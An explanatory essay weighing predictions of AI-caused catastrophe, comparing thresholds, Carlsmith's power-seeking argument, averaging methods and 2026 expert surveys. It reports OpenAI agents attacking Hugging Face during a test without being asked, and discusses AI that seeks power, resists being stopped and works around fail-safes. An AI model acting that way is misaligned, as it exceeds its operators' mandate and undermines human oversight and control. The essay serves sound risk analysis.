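# How Credible Are Predictions of AI-Caused Catastrophe?

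## What AI warnings predict and what would make one credible

Predictions of AI-caused catastrophe are claims that artificial intelligence, or people and institutions using it, could do damage on a very large scale, from a costly failure of infrastructure to the extinction of humanity. By 2026 the heads of AI companies, some of their employees and at least one national security service were issuing such warnings, while other specialists were calling some of the warnings far-fetched. The evidence includes arguments about how advanced AI would behave, surveys of experts, forecasting contests, laboratory trials and records of incidents. How strongly this evidence supports a warning depends on the event the warning predicts, and three warnings from September and October 2026 predict very different events.

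In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried about swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

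LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports on an annual speech by Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5. McCallum said that of all the ways people might misuse AI, he gave most weight to its potential to "change the stakes" on existing or new bioweapons. He added that this had not happened yet.

Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions. He wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that he also described the risk from today's models as low.

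"AI catastrophe" can mean an economic disaster with perhaps no deaths, an epidemic of unstated size, or human extinction. Someone could think the botnet likely and extinction absurd, or the reverse, without contradiction.

### Thresholds

For measurement, a catastrophe is an event above a stated threshold of deaths or damage. The trouble is that researchers state different thresholds.

Two of the thresholds in use come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions) in May and June 2026 about a smaller and a much larger event. A third threshold comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer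 anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. The fourth threshold is extinction, the event in Hubinger's warning.

| Threshold | Deaths required | Other ways to cross it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm event | At least 50 | $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute, for the years to 2050 |
| "Catastrophic" harm | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a comparable scale | Saeri and colleagues, for 2025 to 2030 |
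| A tenth of humanity | More than about 800 million within five years | None | Forecasting Research Institute, for dates to 2100 |
| Extinction | Everyone, about 8 billion | None | Hubinger's warning, for the next decade |

The death tolls at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of more than 100 million, and the probability estimates vary with the death toll. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the 50-death event a 62% chance by 2050, but gave the death of a tenth of humanity only a 1% chance if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Any of these numbers could appear in a headline about "the risk of AI catastrophe."

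A major harm event is defined by 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the Delphi threshold is a million deaths or the same $100 billion. The first definition equates a death with $2 billion and the second with $100,000. An AI-caused transport accident that killed 60 people would count as a major harm event but fall far short of the Delphi threshold. Amodei's botnet would meet both on money alone. The FBI's total for reported cybercrime losses in 2025 was nearly $21 billion, so a $100 billion event would equal almost five such years.

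The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the Delphi study, also counts the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a total surveillance state and global democratic collapse as catastrophic. Experts who foresaw several types of harm had to use the highest severity level that any of those harms reached. Two experts who both answered "15%" may therefore have had different disasters in mind. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They say authoritarian lock-in, for example, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

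### Four routes to harm

An event of any size can result from deliberate misuse or from an accident. McCallum's warning concerns misuse, in which AI makes it easier for someone to do damage on purpose. In an accident, a system makes an error or people act on one, and nobody intends the damage. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* relays a report that armed US troops nearly boarded a Chinese ship before the military realised it was relying on a chatbot's inaccurate output.

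AI systems may also act against their operators' wishes. Amodei's warning starts from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to. McCallum, too, distinguished this risk from misuse, describing it as "posed by AI itself".

The remaining route is indirect harm, where AI is one of several causes and contributes through people, markets or institutions, so no single machine or party has to be at fault. Saeri and colleagues asked about two possible forms: power becoming concentrated among the owners of AI systems, and competition pushing companies to release unsafe systems.

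The lines between categories of AI risk are blurred. SCAI, a conference on AI convened by Singapore's government, lists "willful indifference" alongside accident and intention. A company that knows its product is dangerous and sells it anyway fits neither misuse nor accident very well. The Delphi researchers had the same trouble classifying an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, which plausibly belonged in two of their categories.

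The distinction still matters because evidence about one route may not apply to another. A trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work is evidence about misuse, but not about whether an agent will obey its operator. The routes forecasters expect also differ from those in the headlines. When the Forecasting Research Institute survey asked how a major harm event would come about, participants most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They named deliberate weaponisation by humans and transport accidents less often.

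### Basic terms

Discussions of AI risk borrow several terms from engineering and forecasting.

- A hazard is a source of possible damage. An AI model that can find and exploit flaws in software is a hazard even if nobody ever uses it for an attack.
- Harm is the damage itself. When hackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026, the spoiled food was harm.
- Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths.
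- A reference class is the set of past events that someone takes as similar enough to a predicted one to supply a starting probability. For an AI-assisted epidemic it might be all past attacks with biological weapons.
- A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens first. The 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 assumes that AI progress is rapid by 2030, and it leaves open how likely that is.
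- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs.

The choice of reference class often decides an argument before AI is discussed. Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history, although the country trains nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Based on that record, the starting probability of an attack that kills millions is very low.

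In an earlier essay that Transformer quotes, Amodei in effect replies that the record will stop being a guide, because renting a powerful AI would give malicious people skill they lack. He fears that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill millions. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, makes the opposing point that people with the skill mostly do not want to use it that way. Who is right depends on why attacks have been so rare. AI could change a great deal if the main obstacle was a lack of skill, but would change much less if it was a lack of motive.

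### What a complete warning contains

A complete warning names an event, a period, a probability and a mechanism, meaning the steps that would lead to the event. Few public warnings have all four. Two more warnings came in the same months. NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* describes a warning from Andreas Stuhlmüller, who heads the AI company Elicit.

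| Who warned | Event | Period | Probability | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A swarm able to take over the internet; hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 6 to 12 months | None | More capable agents that misbehave as those in the Hugging Face attack did |
| McCallum | Terrorists with existing or new bioweapons; no size given | None | None | Safeguards fail and AI passes on dangerous knowledge, or AI generates new pathogens |
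| Hubinger | Death of all humans | A decade | Over 10% | AI far beyond human ability arrives before anyone knows how to align it |
| Coxon | Death of all humans | To the end of the decade | None | Companies race to build AI that improves itself |
| Stuhlmüller | Attacks on power, finance, internet or water | One year | "Plausible" | AI-powered cyberattacks |

Only Hubinger gives a probability. Words such as "could" and "plausible" are compatible with a chance of one in three or one in ten thousand. Stuhlmüller advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption, with equipment that can cost thousands of dollars, but readers can't judge whether that is worth the money without knowing how likely the disruption is.

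Retellings can change a forecast's time period. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* changed this to "by the end of the decade", and a column in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) gave what is evidently the same estimate as the chance that humanity is wiped out by 2030. If the danger were equal in every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the rewording more than doubles the claim. The exaggeration is probably larger still, since Hubinger expects the danger to come from future systems rather than present ones.

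### Five tests

Five questions help separate warnings that deserve weight from those with little support. If a warning fails one of them, there is less reason to believe it, but the failure isn't evidence that the warning is false, since a vague, self-interested or untested prediction can still come true.

A warning should specify the event clearly enough that two people who disagree about it can agree afterwards on whether it came true. "Taking over the entire internet" is vague. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says the useful question is what "take over" means operationally, given that the internet runs on many separate networks and technologies. Amodei's damage figure is easier to check.

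*Is each causal step stated?* Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, objected that anyone can invent science-fiction plots without showing how to get "from the concept to reality". Other specialists supplied some of the missing steps. A traditional botnet costs its owner little to run, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed out that commercial AI providers can cut an attacker off, and that an attacker who uses freely downloadable models still has to pay for the computing. The Hugging Face attack also happened in a test without the usual safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, however, described a smaller event than Amodei's that would take fewer steps. He thought persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage,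 because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers.

Spelling out the steps matters because their probabilities multiply. If an outcome needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%. At 50% a step, it drops to about 3%. Moderate disagreement about each step becomes a tenfold disagreement about the outcome. But this calculation covers only one path, and an outcome that several paths can reach is more likely than any one of them.

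An observation supports a warning only if it is more likely if the warning is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives a warning a 10% chance of being true, then sees a test result that is four times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or a probability of about 31%. If the result were equally likely either way, the probability would stay at 10%.

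The Hugging Face attack is real evidence about how agents behave, because OpenAI's agents could have kept to their task and did not. It is much weaker evidence about whether a swarm could seize the internet, since agents incapable of that might have behaved the same way. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a bioweapons project. This does little to settle the dispute between someone who fears such a project in five years' time and someone who thinks it fanciful, because both would have expected it. Similarly, Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of seizing the internet, so a year without a takeover would not prove him wrong.

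*Does the method or the forecaster have a record on similar questions?* A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Hubinger's figure is an informed person's belief about an unprecedented event. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe rather than calibrated frequencies. Superforecasters do have a record, but they earned it on questions that resolved within a few years at most, not on questions about 2100.

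*Does the warner gain from being believed?* Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for limits on the whole industry. McCallum announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre in the same speech as his warning. Coxon, by contrast, gave up a job. He also described an incentive to understate the danger, saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

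## Arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade reached the public without the reasoning behind it. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes a television interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the figure "not unreasonable" and the presenter responded only with astonishment. The article expresses dismay that so few people had asked where such claims come from.

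One way to estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The estimate may still be wrong, but readers can see which step they doubt.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a calculation of this kind about AI systems that take power from humans and keep it. More money, computing power or influence helps with almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective could have reason to gather power and resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

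The argument covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The final event is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. This need not involve extinction, so his estimate and Hubinger's measure different things.

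In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters how likely the same premises were, and *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their answers. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. In each row, the "so far" columns show the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

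| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
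| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. They rest on his judgements about engineering and incentives. Alignment is hard because developers train AI on behaviour they can measure and do not directly control its objectives. He still gave the alignment premise only 40%, because penalising visible power-seeking during training might prevent much of it and ordinary testing should expose many problems before release. He gave 65% to the premise of trillion-dollar damage because he expected the less responsible developers to deploy risky systems and put pressure on others to follow. Much of the remaining 35% reflects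 his expectation that smaller accidents would come first and might prompt a response.

Carlsmith's figures imply a 13.5% chance of the trillion-dollar disaster, surprisingly close to the roughly 10% implied by the superforecasters' figures. The damage would be ten times the $100 billion threshold for a major harm event, or roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree mainly about what would follow. The superforecasters thought it very unlikely that losses on that scale would grow into a permanent loss of human control. Carlsmith points out that the gap on the last premise is partly about values, since it depends on how bad a future run by AI would be.

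In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, but modest increases are enough to double the product, such as raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. A reader who believes in 2026 that such systems are feasible and that companies have every reason to build them can set the first two premises to 100%, which gives a total of 9.9% with Carlsmith's other figures.

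Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of the argument, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers estimated the overall probability of catastrophe, with answers from 0.00002% to more than 77% and a median just under 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest. Thorstad put the probability that alignment would be difficult at 0.1%, while Soares put it at 95%. Thorstad wanted a better argument that capable systems would tend to seek power at all. Soares expected society to respond so incompetently that things could go badly even if alignment were fairly easy.

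### Problems with multiplying

Splitting a step into smaller ones shouldn't change the answer, but in practice it can lower it, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If a step has a 40% chance, two equally likely halves should get about 63% each, since 63% of 63% is about 40%. Someone who gives each half a noncommittal 50% ends up with 25%, and every further split lowers the total again. Carlsmith tested himself by compressing the argument into three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He thought this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

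Soares also objected that Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could instead list what has to go right for humanity to avoid one. If five safeguards must all hold and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance of safety is 33%. Someone who tends to give each item on a list an 80% chance can therefore arrive at a low or a high risk, depending on which list they use.

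Safeguards can also back one another up. In what safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model, an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. With four independent layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is about 6%. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on a model of this type, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should expect a higher risk than this calculation gives, because the layers are related.

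Carlsmith's multiplication allows for such relations, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But it is hard to imagine those premises being true properly when estimating the next probability. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives an example from American politics. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Silver later acknowledged that 2% had been far too low, though one upset cannot prove that. titotal thinks Silver probably overlooked the connections between stages. A candidate who survives the early contests is likely to have the kind of support that wins the later ones.

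The same thing could happen with AI. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage after years of smaller accidents, that would probably mean institutions respond badly to such accidents. People at that point should therefore consider further escalation more likely than we do today.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises seems to give lower answers than estimating the whole outcome directly. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the medians of the separate answers need not multiply to the median of the overall estimates. But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve reviewers, gave premises that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%, and he had raised this problem as one of his objections.

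The product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. People might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy ones that do not look attractive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His 5% also excludes catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong humans, such as a terrorist with a bioweapon or a dictator with an automated army.

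### Averaging estimates that differ widely

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, who has a background in health economics, asked what follows from being very unsure about each step towards an AI catastrophe. He searched two online forums for models that put a probability on every step, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He then asked 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of them self-described experts, to give probabilities for similar premises. His questions set no deadline and assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe.

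Bates thought this figure hid how much the respondents disagreed. He borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the puzzle of why humans see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied those answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around one in 20 were 50% or more.

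A low answer for one step has a large effect because high answers for later steps cannot make up for it. Multiplying four steps at 60% and one at 10% gives about 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% does not change the product. Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% from the full spread of answers.

Much of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the kind of average Bates chose. He confirmed in comments on the essay that he took the geometric mean of the odds. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, their simple average is 25.5%. Their odds are 1:99 and 1:1, and the geometric mean of those is the square root of 1/99 × 1, or roughly 1:10, which is a probability of about 9%.

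The right average depends on what the numbers represent. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the simple average is correct. Out of 1,000 such cases, we would expect 5 catastrophes from the 500 at 1% and 250 from the 500 at 50%, for a total of 255, or 25.5%. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's imperfect readings of the same evidence, because one alarmed person can dominate a simple average. If one forecaster in ten says 50%, the simple average is at least 5% whatever the other nine say.

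Bates describes his simulated results as worlds that humanity might be living in. If that is right, their simple average is the better measure of the overall risk. Readers of the essay put that average at about 9.7%, six times his headline figure.

Picking answers at random also distorts the average when people are consistently optimistic or pessimistic. If an optimist gives two steps 10% each and a pessimist gives them 90% each, their overall estimates are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, it also produces two hybrids at 9%, and the average falls to 25%. Real optimists and pessimists tend to be consistent too, and Bates concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle" when answers to different steps are correlated. His stronger point is that a moderate average can hide a large chance that the risk is small and a small chance that it is enormous.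 A government might want different plans for each.

### Three grounds for a probability

All these calculations start from somebody's guess about each step. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this makes the calculations unfit as a basis for law. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement.

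Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. Without past cases, people can still estimate a probability from a theory if it describes the situation well enough. For example, someone who knows that a jewel is in one of six identical busts can give each bust a one-in-six chance.

Estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts have both kinds of support. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can estimate how often large ones occur from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. Physics and data from nuclear tests show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers can therefore estimate the probability that an impact will end civilisation without having seen one do so.

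Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither a suitable reference class nor a sound theory for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these indicates whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theoretical approaches, such as estimating the computing power AI needs from the computation in a human brain, rest on shakier assumptions than asteroid physics and do not address control. Forecasters are left with judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster's good record does not make such an estimate credible, partly because it is hard to detect overestimates of very rare events from a record.

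Extrapolating from past cases can mislead even when there are many of them. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the chance of an attack fell steadily as the death toll rose. Extending that trend line to human extinction gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause it in the next 50 years. But this means extending data on death tolls up to the thousands to a death toll in the billions. If the line bent very slightly downwards, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. The line's slope also changed considerably over the decades in the study, before anyone had AI to help with an attack.

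Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about unprecedented events all the time, and that numbers make those claims clearer than words such as "negligible". People who give numbers can also work out how much news should change their views. For example, someone might put the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happens, that person may have to raise the extinction estimate by as much as a hundredfold. Someone who started at 10% and gave the attack an 80% chance could raise the estimate to 12.5% at most, because they already thought the attack was likely.

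Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still predicting that it would not happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasts based on judgement can be more accurate than vague commentary on an unusual event. It supports forecasts of extinction less strongly, because there have been many invasions, evidence about this one arrived every week, and the outcome was known within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities, but they object to governments acting on estimates that differ by orders of magnitude and that nobody can explain to the people who would be burdened by the resulting policies.

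A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a harder problem for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" it, as they maintain. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks whether policies should also be worthwhile if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their estimates, so high estimates deserve more scrutiny than low ones. That may be a good principle for a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

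### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also give their own argument against expecting catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

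Their case rests partly on the claim that AI will change the world slowly. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that many bottlenecks stand between a more capable AI system and its effects on the world, good or bad, and that the effects will take decades rather than months or years. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan distinguishes a new method, such as a language model, from the products companies build with it, the first people to use those products, and the slower changes as others adapt. On this view, society has time to notice and correct problems.

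The essay's other main claim is that people have many ways to control AI without solving alignment perfectly or having a person approve every action. They can audit and monitor systems, install fail-safes, or give each system only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor add that humans are powerful because of their tools rather than their raw intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically be more powerful.

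If they are right, several of Carlsmith's probabilities are too high. Halving the ones for alignment difficulty, trillion-dollar damage and the loss of human power would cut his overall estimate from 5% to about 0.6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor defended the position again in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), answering a critic who agrees that AI's economic effects have so far looked normal but doubts that its dangers will. The critic points to cyberattacks and biology, and argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because new abilities emerge in it, and that this justifies restricting what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that attacks and accidents do less damage. This alternative depends on investments that, as they acknowledge, governments have been reluctant to make.

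In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The main candidate for a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan is not very worried about it, but his endorsement of the framework depends heavily on that judgement. There are no past cases of recursive self-improvement in AI and no agreed theory of how fast it would go, so by the standard he and Kapoor apply to extinction forecasts, a low probability for it is also a guess.

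In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That has no bearing on whether it is true. The blogger also calls technical progress on alignment urgent, which is a substantial disagreement. Fail-safes and access limits work well for machines that do not look for ways around them, but Carlsmith worries about machines that do. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test are some evidence for his view, although the test ran without the usual safety classifiers.

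Slow adoption is also a better reason to expect delayed benefits than delayed harm. A bank or hospital has to change how its staff work before it gains much from AI. Neither an attacker nor an AI agent acting on its own needs the victim to reorganise anything. Narayanan partly concedes this when he says the bottlenecks matter especially to those who want to get something useful out of AI.

### What argument alone can establish

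A causal argument can show that a catastrophe is possible by describing a series of steps, each of which could lead to the next. It can also show where that series might stop. The catastrophe Carlsmith describes would not happen, for instance, if testing caught power-seeking before release or if people responded to smaller accidents in time.

An argument that describes how AI could cause a catastrophe cannot establish how often that would happen. The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument considered the same six premises, but their estimates of the overall probability differed by a factor of more than three million. To narrow that range, researchers need to observe how often AI systems seek power and how often safeguards stop them. Some risk models replace guesses about individual steps with test results.

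## Surveys of experts

Carlsmith's twelve reviewers each studied a long argument and assigned a probability to every step. Survey researchers usually ask hundreds or thousands of experts only how likely the outcome is, and leave each expert to imagine the steps leading to it. This gives a far better picture of what informed people as a group believe, but averaging their answers won't remove a mistake that many of them share.

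In two studies from 2026, researchers asked experts about AI catastrophes and got results that are hard to reconcile.

### Two panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it started in June 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Panelists answer new questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell a change of opinion from a change in who replied.

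In the ninth wave of its survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035.

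Multiplying the experts' medians gives a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035. A constant risk of about 4% a year would produce similar figures, so the typical expert does not seem to predict a sudden jump in danger.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's answers:

| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
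|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach this size, since some expected smaller ones to prompt protective laws first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who assessed his premises had disagreed on much the same question.

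In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow one. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some panellists who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On this view, a nuclear war in which both sides used AI to choose targets might count. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

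Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds between September and November 2025. They asked 272 experts about 24 types of risk, including discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

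For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. Putting 20 points on the top level meant a 20% chance of catastrophe. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

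The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, followed by the concentration of power at 18%. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates fell to 12% for each of the top two and from 17% to 7% for competition between developers, but none fell below 5%.

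### Why the odds differ

LEAP's answers imply a 15% chance of a major harm event by 2031. The Delphi experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by September 2030. Their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher than LEAP's and their threshold for financial loss was the same, so on those criteria their estimate should have been lower than LEAP's.

Combining the Delphi risks makes the gap look much worse. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance that none of them would is 0.9^18, or about 15%, which leaves about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe.

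Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They did not assess the joint probability, and they think the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Some of the categories also overlap. If all the risks came true together or not at all, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure. The published averages are therefore compatible with an overall chance anywhere from about 20% to near certainty.

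The Delphi figure for one risk is still 21.5%, while LEAP's figure for all risks combined is 15%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of average, because LEAP's figures are medians and the Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports both averages for a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers gave extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. If the Delphi answers had the same ratio of mean to median, their median would be about 12%, which is below LEAP's 15%.

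The two groups of researchers also asked about different things. LEAP's question concerns an event, while the Delphi experts estimated total harm over five years, and harm from something like discrimination or unemployment can build up without any single disaster. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of biased AI decisions under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the cost over five years would be $100 billion, enough for the top level of the scale.

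Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", which most people would take to mean a single disaster.

Each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk, covering ten kinds of harm at once, so readers cannot tell how much of the 21.5% refers to a million deaths and how much to money, rights or democracy. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030.

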